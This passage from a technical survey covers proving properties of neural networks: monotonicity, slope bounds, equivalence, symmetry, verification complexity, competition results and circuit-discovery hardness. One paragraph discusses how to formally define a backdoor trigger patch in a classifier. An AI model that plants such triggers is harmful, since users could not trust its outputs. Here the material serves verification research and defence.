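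Spot checks can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict reoffending from criminal records, with a penalty that discouraged such violations. For one person in the data, varying each of the four relevant features separately produced no violation, but lowering several of them together raised the risk score.

The simplest sufficient test for monotonicity is whether all the weights are non-negative. If they are, raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the output cannot fall. But few monotone functions pass this test, because ReLU networks with non-negative weights compute only convex functions. For example, min(x1, x2) is monotone but not convex.

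A less restrictive test multiplies the weights along each path from a chosen input to the output. If all the products are non-negative, the network is monotone in that input. Liu and colleagues also state this test in a matrix form, which for a network W2·ReLU(W1·x) requires only that the entries of W2·W1 be non-negative. That form is unsound because each entry is a sum over paths, so a positive product can outweigh a negative one. For example, 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has path products 2 and −1, which add up to 1, yet the function falls as x rises towards zero.

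Our example fails the path test because the path from x2 through the ReLU has the product −0.98. But g is monotone, because none of its slopes, (0, 0.99) and (1.02, 0.01), is negative. The direct path adds 0.99 to the slope in x2, and the ReLU path subtracts at most 0.98.

The exact test finds the smallest slope in any region that actually occurs. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), the slope in the input xⱼ is

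Σ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ·zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Liu and colleagues minimize this sum with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unit, two inequalities force zᵢ to agree with the sign of the pre-activation:

wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢ·zᵢ and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ·(1 − zᵢ),

where uᵢ and lᵢ are the largest and smallest values the pre-activation can take. If the minimum is not negative, the function is monotone.

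The inequalities matter because some combinations of on and off units never occur. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its slope is z1 − z2, which would be −1 if only the second unit were on. But the second unit is on only when x is above 1, where the first is on too, so the minimum slope is 0. We don't need a solver for g, because its slope in x2 is 0.99 − 0.98·z, which is at least 0.01, and its slope in x1 is 1.02·z, which is at least 0.

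With 100 units in the first layer, the program took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with about 1,000 whole-number variables. But a solver that runs out of time still returns a valid lower bound on the slope, and if that bound isn't negative, the proof is complete. Many of the networks they certified would have failed the path test. In one, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product.

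Wurm gives a short proof that testing monotonicity is hard in general. One can translate a logical formula into a network h whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is zero everywhere exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Adding an input t between 0 and 1 gives a new network, ReLU(h(z) − t). Wherever h(z) is positive, raising t from 0 lowers the output. The new network is therefore monotone in t only if h is zero everywhere, so a test for monotonicity would also decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Wurm notes that this hardness result was already known for ReLU networks from work on rules extracted from networks, the subject of *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025).

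Liu and colleagues split deeper networks into blocks of two layers and test each block separately. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too, but a monotone network can contain blocks that are not monotone. For example, two consecutive blocks that each multiply by −1 together form a monotone function. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training every block to be monotone, increasing the penalty until the test succeeds. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) similarly alternates between training and certification. Other work builds monotonicity into the architecture. The network in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) combines non-negative weights with maximum and minimum operations, which also preserve order, and can still approximate any continuous monotone function. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*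 (2025) achieves similar generality by alternating activation functions that level off on opposite sides.

None of this helps someone who has to use a trained subgraph as it is. Bounding the slopes approximately is more useful in that case. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every slope in a region. They tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, varying one feature over its whole range and holding the person's other features fixed. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the prediction never falls as weekly working hours rise. They proved the same for age in 40 people and for capital gains in 5. The figures don't show whether each remaining case is a real violation or only reflects loose bounds.

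### Why being close to the maximum does not make g monotone

Suppose we change one weight of g from −0.98 to −1.00:

g′(x1, x2) = 0.99·x2 + ReLU(1.02·x1 − 1.00·x2).

This approximates max(x1, x2) better. The corner check from the previous section gives errors between −0.01 and 0.02 on the unit square, so the worst error falls from 0.03 to 0.02. But unlike max(x1, x2), g′ is not monotonic. Where the ReLU is on, g′ equals 1.02·x1 − 0.01·x2, so at x1 = 1, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1.02 to 1.01.

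An error bound limits how badly monotonicity can fail. If the error always lies between −0.01 and 0.02, raising an input can lower the output by at most 0.03, because the maximum itself doesn't fall. The actual fall is 0.01. That would be good enough for many purposes, but not where the output must never fall. Anyone who needs that guarantee has to prove monotonicity for the component itself, because a good match with a monotone formula doesn't establish it.

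The same is true of slopes in general. Adding a triangular bump of height 0.01 and width 0.0002 to a function hardly changes its values, but creates slopes of 100.

### Bounded slope

A function f has slope bound L on a region if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the Lipschitz constant of g on the unit square is the length of its longer slope vector, (1.02, 0.01), which is about 1.02. A slope bound extends the result of a single test to nearby inputs. Since g(0.5, 0.2) = 0.512, the output at any input within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.2) must be between 0.40 and 0.62.

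The slope bounds of two components multiply when the components run in sequence and add when their outputs are summed, as at a skip connection. A ReLU has slope at most 1, and a matrix has slope at most its norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For a plain stack of layers, the product of the matrix norms is therefore an upper bound on the slope of the whole stack.

To apply this to g, we can pass x2 through its own ReLU, which changes nothing because x2 is never negative here. The first matrix then has rows (0, 1) and (1.02, −0.98) and norm 1.61. The second is (0.99, 1), with norm 1.41. The product of the norms is 2.27, more than twice the true value, so this test could not even prove that the slope is below 2.

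The reason is that the two matrices respond most strongly to different movements of the hidden units. The first matrix stretches most when x1 rises and x2 falls, which moves the two hidden units in opposite directions. But the second matrix adds the hidden units, so it responds most when they move together. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that the product is exact only if every activation layer can turn the most stretched output direction of one matrix into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. They also calculate that if these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five matrices.

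Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard even with a single hidden layer. The slope of M2·ReLU(M1·x) at a given input is M2·D·M1, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over all on/off patterns that occur. If every pattern can occur, finding it means maximizing a convex function over the corners of a cube with one dimension per unit. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from optimization problems of this type. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

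Jordan and Dimakis built an exact method, LipMIP, which describes both the network and its slopes in a mixed-integer program. They used it to measure how far off other methods are on small networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units. One network distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and they computed its slope in small neighbourhoods of images. The other was trained on synthetic data, and they computed its slope over an entire cube.

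| Method | Kind of result | Digits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at randomly chosen inputs | Lower bound | 42% too low | 33% too low |
| CLEVER, a statistical estimate from samples | No guarantee | 37% too low | 28% too high |
| LipMIP | Exact | Exact, in 69 s | Exact, in 39 s |
| LipMIP with fractions allowed for whole numbers | Upper bound | 39% too high | 362% too high |
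| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | 213% too high | 997% too high |

Part of the error in the last row comes from converting between two measures of distance. The statistical estimate was closer than the product of norms on both networks, but it was too low on one and too high on the other, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Random inputs always give a slope that occurs in the network, but they missed the steepest places in both networks.

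The exact method soon becomes too slow as networks get wider. When Shi and colleagues ran it on a network with 32 units per layer, it finished in 16 seconds with a value of 12.13, while their own approximate method gave 12.28 in 7 seconds. At 64 units, the exact method had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best bound by then was 102.64, worse than the 33.02 given by the product of norms. Their approximate method gave 16.30 in 14 seconds.

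The method works backwards through the network, multiplying slopes layer by layer. A unit whose sign is fixed throughout the region contributes a known factor of 0 or 1. Only the other units need a relaxation, and if time allows, the method splits the region so that more signs become fixed. It produces valid bounds for larger networks, but these can be too weak to be useful. For a six-layer image classifier, the average bound was about 1.05 million, compared with about 365 million for the product of norms.

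Attention causes a different difficulty because its scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, and the slope of a product grows with the size of its factors. For example, the slope of x1·x2 is at most √2 on the unit square but unbounded on the whole plane. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a bound requires limits on the input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that attention, with the paper's scaling of the scores, has slope at most 1 if all input vectors have length 1, and gives a larger bound for longer vectors. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports no transformer certified against input changes as large as those certified for convolutional networks.

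### Equivalence of two components

Two components f and h are equivalent on a region if f(x) = h(x) for every x in it, and equivalent to within δ if |f(x) − h(x)| ≤ δ for every such x. The standard approach is to build their difference network, which runs both components on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. Any method that bounds a network's output can then bound the difference between f and h.

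Interval arithmetic, applied to g and g′ separately, puts both between 0 and 2.01 on the unit square, which shows only that they differ by at most 2.01. Following the difference through the network gives a much tighter bound. The terms 0.99·x2 cancel, and the pre-activations of the two ReLUs differ by 0.02·x2, which is between 0 and 0.02. A ReLU preserves order and has slope at most 1, so g is never below g′ and never more than 0.02 above it. The difference is exactly 0.02 at (1, 1).

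This approach is called differential verification, and people use it mainly to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) developed tighter bounds on the difference between corresponding ReLUs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) found that the approach makes some equivalence properties easier to prove but not others, and proposed a new equivalence property that the approach handles well. This property takes the network's confidence into account and covers large parts of the input space instead of small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs.

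The method depends on a correspondence between the units of the two networks. The earlier sections mentioned two ways to compute the maximum of two numbers, which we can write as

x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and ½(x1 + x2) + ½·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ½·ReLU(x2 − x1).

These are equal everywhere. But the second has a unit with no counterpart in the first, and after collecting terms, interval arithmetic shows only that the difference is between −1 and 1. The exact test is easy here because the only crease is at x1 = x2, and the difference is zero on each side of it.

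Exact testing can be computationally hard even for networks with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer. Deciding whether the output stays within a given tolerance of zero is coNP-complete, even when the tolerance is fixed at 1/8. The difficulty comes from depth, because each layer can fold the interval over on itself, so the number of linear regions can double from one layer to the next.

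### Symmetry and independence from an input

A component is invariant under a transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x. For instance, the maximum of two numbers is invariant under swapping them. Sometimes we can prove invariance directly from the weights. If applying T to the input only rearranges the values going into the hidden ReLUs, and ReLUs that trade values have equal output weights, then the output stays the same, because every ReLU applies the same function. The longer of the two formulas for the maximum meets this condition, since swapping x1 and x2 exchanges its two ReLUs and both have output weight ½. The bilinear layers of the previous section are an even simpler case, because their outputs xᵀQx are the same for x and −x whatever the weights are.

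The shorter formula for the maximum computes the same symmetric function but fails the test, because swapping the inputs turns its only ReLU into a different one. The exact test is whether f(x) equals f(T(x)) for every input x. If T is affine, the first layer's weights can absorb it, so this is an equivalence problem between two networks of the same size. Wurm studies a related property, counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, never changes the network's decision. Checking it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

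Independence from an input can be checked in the same way. It holds if no path leads from the input to the output. Otherwise, Wurm takes two copies of the network, gives them separate values for that input and the same values for all others, and checks whether the copies are equivalent.

Trained networks will rarely pass these tests exactly. Our g is not symmetric, since g(1, 0) is 1.02 and g(0, 1) is 0.99. Wurm considers exact independence the wrong specification for a trained model, because a network will fail it if the input correlates with anything in the training data, even when the effect is too small to matter. People usually want the output not to depend appreciably on the input. With a stated tolerance, this becomes a bound on a difference network. Closeness to the maximum does help here, because swapping the inputs doesn't change the true maximum. The errors of g lie between −0.01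 and 0.03, so the swap can change g by at most 0.04.

### Properties that have no formal specification

All of these proofs begin with a mathematical statement of the property. Researchers also make claims such as "this unit detects sarcasm", which no verifier can take as input, whatever the size of the network, because they are not stated mathematically.

A vague worry about backdoors has to be made precise before anything can be proven about it. Wurm defines a backdoor by fixing a patch of the input, a finite list of values that can appear in it, a set of inputs and a target class. The network has a backdoor if some setting of the patch makes it choose the target class for every input in the set. This definition is precise, but it excludes things that most people would call backdoors. For example, the black diamond from the previous section worked on 96% of images, but under Wurm's definition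 a single failure would mean that it was not a backdoor. The definition could instead require success on 95% of inputs, but it would then also have to specify a distribution over inputs.

Some of the definitions needed for the sarcasm unit are easy. The inputs could be all English texts of up to 100 tokens, the unit could count as detecting something when its activation is above 1, and a certain rate of errors could be allowed. It is much harder to define which texts are sarcastic without relying on the network. People could label a list of texts, but then the claim would cover only those texts. If a separate sarcasm classifier supplied the definition, an equivalence proof would show that the unit agrees with the classifier, including where the classifier is wrong. An explicit rule, such as praise followed by a description of something bad, would allow a real proof, but about a much narrower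 concept.

There may be no correct function for identifying sarcasm from text alone. "Lovely weather" is sarcastic in a storm and sincere on a sunny day, so a rule that looks only at the text can't classify it correctly in both cases. The rule would also need the speaker's situation, which the network doesn't receive. A researcher could still prove related formal statements, such as that the unit's activation never falls when a particular feature in an earlier layer becomes stronger. People would have to read examples to judge whether that feature has anything to do with sarcasm.

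## How the cost of proof grows with the network

Proofs about the two-input example g are short because g has one ReLU, which leaves two cases to check. A layer of 512 ReLUs has 2^512 activation patterns, about 10^154, if each unit can be on or off independently. But with only two inputs, most of these patterns cannot occur.

### Counting linear regions

Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs. If we draw the lines one at a time, the k-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the earlier lines cut it into at most k pieces. Each piece divides one existing region in two. The plane starts as one region, so 512 lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 131,329 regions.

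The same total is the sum 1 + 512 + 130,816, which counts the plane, the lines, and the pairs of lines. With three inputs we also add the number of triples, and with d inputs we continue up to groups of d, so the count grows roughly as the d-th power of the number of units. For 10 inputs, the layer can have about 3 × 10^20 regions, and for 512 inputs or more, all 2^512 patterns can occur.

Depth can multiply the number of regions even when a network has only one input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it ten times gives 512 peaks with 1,024 straight pieces. The ten applications use 20 ReLUs across ten layers, while 20 ReLUs in a single layer can make at most 21 pieces.

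These are upper limits, and many networks seem to stay far below them. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) compares estimated region counts with a theoretical bound. For four layers of 128 units, the bound is 4.4 × 10^15 and the estimate is about 7,060. Going from two layers to four multiplies the bound by about 66 million but raises the estimate only from about 4,400 to 7,060. Such estimates can be too low, because a count based on sampled inputs misses any region that no sample hits. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that training by gradient descent leads to fewer regions.

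Counting a network's regions first could help decide whether a proof is feasible, but the same paper shows that exact counting is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is NP-hard under most definitions of a region. The paper discusses six definitions, which can give different counts. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the previous section has two main activation patterns but is a single straight line.

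The number of regions is also only a rough guide to how much work a proof takes, since a million regions need not be checked separately if one argument covers them all.

### What NP-completeness implies

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports that Katz and colleagues proved the general verification problem coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and many outputs, and it extends the result to a single output. The opposite question, whether some input violates the property, is NP-complete, which is why people often call verification itself NP-complete.

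The proof of hardness turns a logical formula, made of clauses such as "A or not B or C", into a network. Inputs a, b and c stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise, so adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of false clauses. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 could make this sum zero even when the formula can't be satisfied. A second output therefore adds up ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½) over all variables, which is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

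If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network, so a verifier that always finishes quickly must sometimes answer "unknown" or make mistakes.

But this doesn't establish anything about any particular network. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every assignment for 100 variables would take about 10^30 runs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 networks. Hard cases do exist, and *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) rejects in its title the idea that they are all contrived networks that any small disturbance of the weights would make easy.

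### From intervals to case splits

Verifiers usually try a cheap method first and add computation only where it fails. The cheapest is interval arithmetic, which in the previous section gave an upper bound of 2.01 for g on the unit square. The true maximum is 1.03. In

g(x1, x2) = 0.99·x2 + ReLU(1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2),

the first term reaches its maximum of 0.99 only when x2 is 1, and the ReLU reaches its maximum of 1.02 only when x2 is 0. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima, even though no single value of x2 gives both. In a deep network, each layer starts from the widened ranges of the layer before, so the excess tends to grow.

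A linear relaxation keeps more information by bounding each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. In g, l is −0.98 and u is 1.02, so the upper line is 0.51·z + 0.4998. Putting in z = 1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2 gives

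g ≤ 0.5202·x1 + 0.4902·x2 + 0.4998,

which is at most 1.51 on the unit square. The two x2 terms have partly cancelled, which they could not do as intervals.

We can choose α in the lower line, and the best choice depends on what we want to prove. To prove that g is never less than x1, we need a lower bound on g − x1. With α = 0, the bound is 0.99·x2 − x1, which can be as low as −1. With α = 1, it is 0.02·x1 + 0.01·x2, which is never negative, so the proof succeeds. For g − x2, α = 0 gives the better bound, −0.01·x2. Together, these two bounds show that g is never more than 0.01 below max(x1, x2). We found the same lower limit earlier by checking the corners of three triangles, but this time we didn't have to list any regions.

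Relaxation alone isn't enough for the upper limit, since its bound of 1.51 is well above the true maximum of 1.03. Splitting the problem once, into two cases, gives the exact maximum. If the ReLU is on, g equals 1.02·x1 + 0.01·x2, which is at most 1.03. If it is off, g equals 0.99·x2, which is at most 0.99.

A verifier should also use the condition that defines each case. To prove g ≥ x1 by splitting, we must show that 0.99·x2 − x1 is non-negative when the ReLU is off. Over the whole square, this expression falls as low as −1, at (1, 0), but the ReLU is on there, so that point doesn't belong to this case. Since z is at most zero whenever the ReLU is off, adding a positive multiple β of z never raises the expression. With β = 1/1.02, the x1 terms cancel and leave 0.029·x2, which is never negative.

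The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two kinds of adjustable number. Ladner and colleagues say that it propagates linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, improves the slopes α by gradient ascent, and splits unresolved cases, using terms in β to account for the split conditions. For smaller networks it can also use the mixed-integer programs from the previous section. Each bound takes little time to compute, but k undecided ReLUs can require up to 2^k cases. In practice there are often far fewer, because fixing one ReLU narrows the ranges of later ones and a case needs no further splits once its bound is good enough.

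### What verifiers handled in 2026

The 2026 competition drew eleven teams, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported for the year before. α,β-CROWN won, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier decides it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks:

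| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
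| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine the difficulty of a proof. The VGG16 properties concern small changes to one image, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all of them, and these changes presumably leave most ReLUs fixed. The success rates are not directly comparable, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude properties that a simple relaxation could prove.

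Verification methods have improved considerably on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns and have 300 ReLUs each. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three verifiers decided all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Splitting is important to this result, since a baseline program that uses relaxations with adjustable slopes but never splits proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

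The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network represents its function. One benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It turns stable units, which never switch in the given region, into unstable ones. For example, a unit that is always on outputs its input z, which equals ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t for any number t. Replacing the unit with this expression introduces two ReLUs, both of which are unstable if z can be on either side of t.

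The word "proved" in the table depends on the verifier being correct, because the competition doesn't yet require certificates. An incorrect claim that a property holds is normally caught only if another program finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark's creators had removed most properties with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

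### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

The transformers in the table have two or three layers and three attention heads, and are much smaller than VGG16. Each attention score is a sum of products q·k, where q comes from one token and k from another. These products make outputs hard to bound, just as they did slopes.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao's *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) sets out the usual bounds, which replace the curved surface q·k with planes above and below it. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, one valid upper plane is q and another is k. At q = k = ½ the product is ¼, but both planes give ½. Splitting the range of q in half halves the largest gap, but no number of splits removes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after a single split.

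Taking the minimum of the two planes would be more accurate, but the result is not a plane, and the number of combinations to track grows exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao avoid this by writing the minimum of q and k as q − ReLU(q − k), which lets them use existing ReLU relaxations. They tested the method on ten small text classifiers, including versions of TinyBERT, and obtained better bounds than an earlier method on most of the 1,400 tasks.

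*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced that earlier method, the first verifier for transformers. It had to handle not only the products but also the fact that attention mixes positions, so a change to one word affects the bounds for all the others.

The softmax makes the problem of shared inputs worse. With two scores a and b, the first attention weight is e^a/(e^a + e^b). If b is 0 and a ranges from 0 to 1, the weight lies between 0.50 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic puts the numerator between 1 and 2.72 and the denominator between 2 and 3.72, so its range for the weight is 0.27 to 1.36, even though no attention weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + e^(b−a)) solves the problem in this example because a appears only once. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues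 (2023) use a decomposition into exponentials and a reciprocal to derive tighter bounds than earlier linear ones. The attention weights then multiply the value vectors, which adds another set of products.

Layer normalization divides each activation by the standard deviation of all the activations at its position. The numerator and denominator again depend on the same inputs. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the bound on the quotient becomes very large. The competition's transformers avoid this by using batch normalization, which divides by a constant after training.

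Exact verification is harder still. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) achieves it only for transformers that replace the softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function, and describes this as an interim solution.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for a larger language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but these count as measurements rather than proofs. The method multiplies an approximate bound by a safety factor chosen by testing, which doesn't guarantee that the result is a true bound. With a factor of 1.5, random samples and deliberate attacks exposed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, they exposed none in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model, though the rate of successful certification at one perturbation size fell from 54% to 40%.

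### The complexity of finding circuits

So far, the function to be verified has been given. Finding a subgraph worth verifying is a separate problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard this problem is for networks without attention, treating individual neurons as nodes. Each of their questions has a local version, about one or a few known inputs, and a global version, about every possible input.

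| What to find or check | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that produce a target output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
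| Whether the output survives ablating any k neurons of a set H | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit and one neuron that it cannot lose | Fast | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Fast | Open |

The two versions in the first row belong to different classes. Anyone can check a proposed circuit for one known input (the local version) by running it, but checking a circuit for all inputs (the global version) is itself a hard problem. The class Σ₂ᵖ describes searches like the global one, which contain a second hard problem. As a result, researchers can efficiently translate the local version into a logical formula and use highly developed programs to solve it, but Adolfi and colleagues show that this isn't possible for the global version.

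A problem that is hard in general can still be manageable when some quantity is small. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable in a quantity k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size. f may grow very fast, but it must not depend on the size of the network.

The robustness question in the table is an example. For a known input, one can answer it by trying every subset of H, which takes 2^20 runs, or about a million, when H has 20 neurons. Doubling the size of the network makes each run slower but adds no runs. By contrast, a search for the best 20 neurons among 10,000 has about 4 × 10^61 candidate sets, and doubling the network multiplies that number by about a million. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that checking robustness over all inputs is fixed-parameter tractable when both H and the number of input units are small.

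Under standard assumptions, most of the other hard questions are not fixed-parameter tractable in any of the natural parameters. Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the circuit is small and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. No fast algorithm can guarantee even a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

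The question in the sixth row of the table is easier because it only requires finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output, and we know at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may contain any number of superfluous neurons. To find one, we can put the neurons in any order and consider removing them one by one. The full network reproduces its own output, and we can assume that an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must break the circuit. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 14 runs for 10,000 neurons.

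Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. A well-known algorithm by Conmy and colleagues goes through components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on the output. Because the algorithm is fast, it probably cannot find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. These circuits can look convincing on the tested inputs and still contain many unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs, so a claim that a published circuit is the smallest possible needs separate evidence.

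These are worst-case results, like those for verification. Trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the empirical evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Structures that make proof affordable

A small number of inputs helps most when the network is also shallow. The two-level lattice networks in the competition have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several verifiers decided every problem. With few inputs, a verifier can also divide the input region into small boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for 3,072 inputs gives too many to check. The number of inputs still appears as an exponent in the running time, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* concludes that no method can do fundamentally better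 than enumeration in this respect. Depth can also cancel the advantage of having few inputs, as the function with 512 peaks showed.

A low-rank weight matrix can have the same effect as few inputs. If a layer's weight matrix has rank 2, its 512 units depend on only two combinations of the inputs, and the layer has at most 131,329 regions even with 3,072 inputs. Trained matrices are usually only close to low rank. Replacing one with the closest rank-2 matrix changes the layer's pre-activations by at most the third-largest singular value times the length of the input vector, and a proof has to account for this error through the rest of the network.

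Sparsity is less reliable. In the network built from a logical formula, each clause unit has only three non-zero input weights, all of them 1 or −1, and the problem is still hard. Sparsity does help when it separates a network into independent parts. Suppose 512 ReLUs form 64 groups of eight, no two groups share an input, and the output is the sum of the groups' outputs. We can then maximize each group separately over a box of inputs, which takes at most 64 × 2^8 = 16,384 cases instead of 2^512.

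In a network without nonlinear steps, all the verification questions that Wurm considers are linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. If every ReLU contributes to the output with a positive weight, as in g, the function is convex and a linear program also finds its minimum exactly. This is why the lower bounds on g needed no splitting and the upper bound did. The maximum of a convex function over a box is always at a corner, so evaluating four points is enough for g, but a box with d inputs has 2^d corners. If the function is also monotone, only one corner needs to be evaluated. Because g is monotone, as proved in the previous section, its maximum on the unit square is g(1,1) = 1.03.

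The remaining option is to train a network so that proofs about it become easier. Certified training adds a penalty based on interval or similar bounds, which favours weights that make easily computed bounds tight. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained in this way. Two of them were trained for small perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. The narrower one classified 83.5% of the unperturbed test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stayed correct under every permitted perturbation. For a network trained for larger perturbations, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

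Even on these networks, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 attempts on the six classifiers undecided after 1,000 seconds each, about 35 days of computation in total. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks tested with small perturbations, the wider one was more accurate on unperturbed images, at 85.4%, but had a lower proven rate of 60.3%. It also timed out on 14.3% of images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and that of the narrower network from 66.0% to 72.6%, so either could be more robust.

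## Proof length against tightness: the Max-of-K transformer

When an exact proof requires too much computation, a shorter proof of a weaker statement may still be feasible. Gross and colleagues measured how much weaker the proven statement becomes as the proof gets shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers and used 102 strategies to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The models are small enough to run on every possible input, so we know their true accuracy and can see how far each bound falls below it.

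### The model and its mechanism

Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, drawn independently and uniformly from 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The transformer has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer and no layer normalization, and it represents each token by 32 numbers. At the last position it outputs 64 scores, one for each possible answer. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. The trained models average 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

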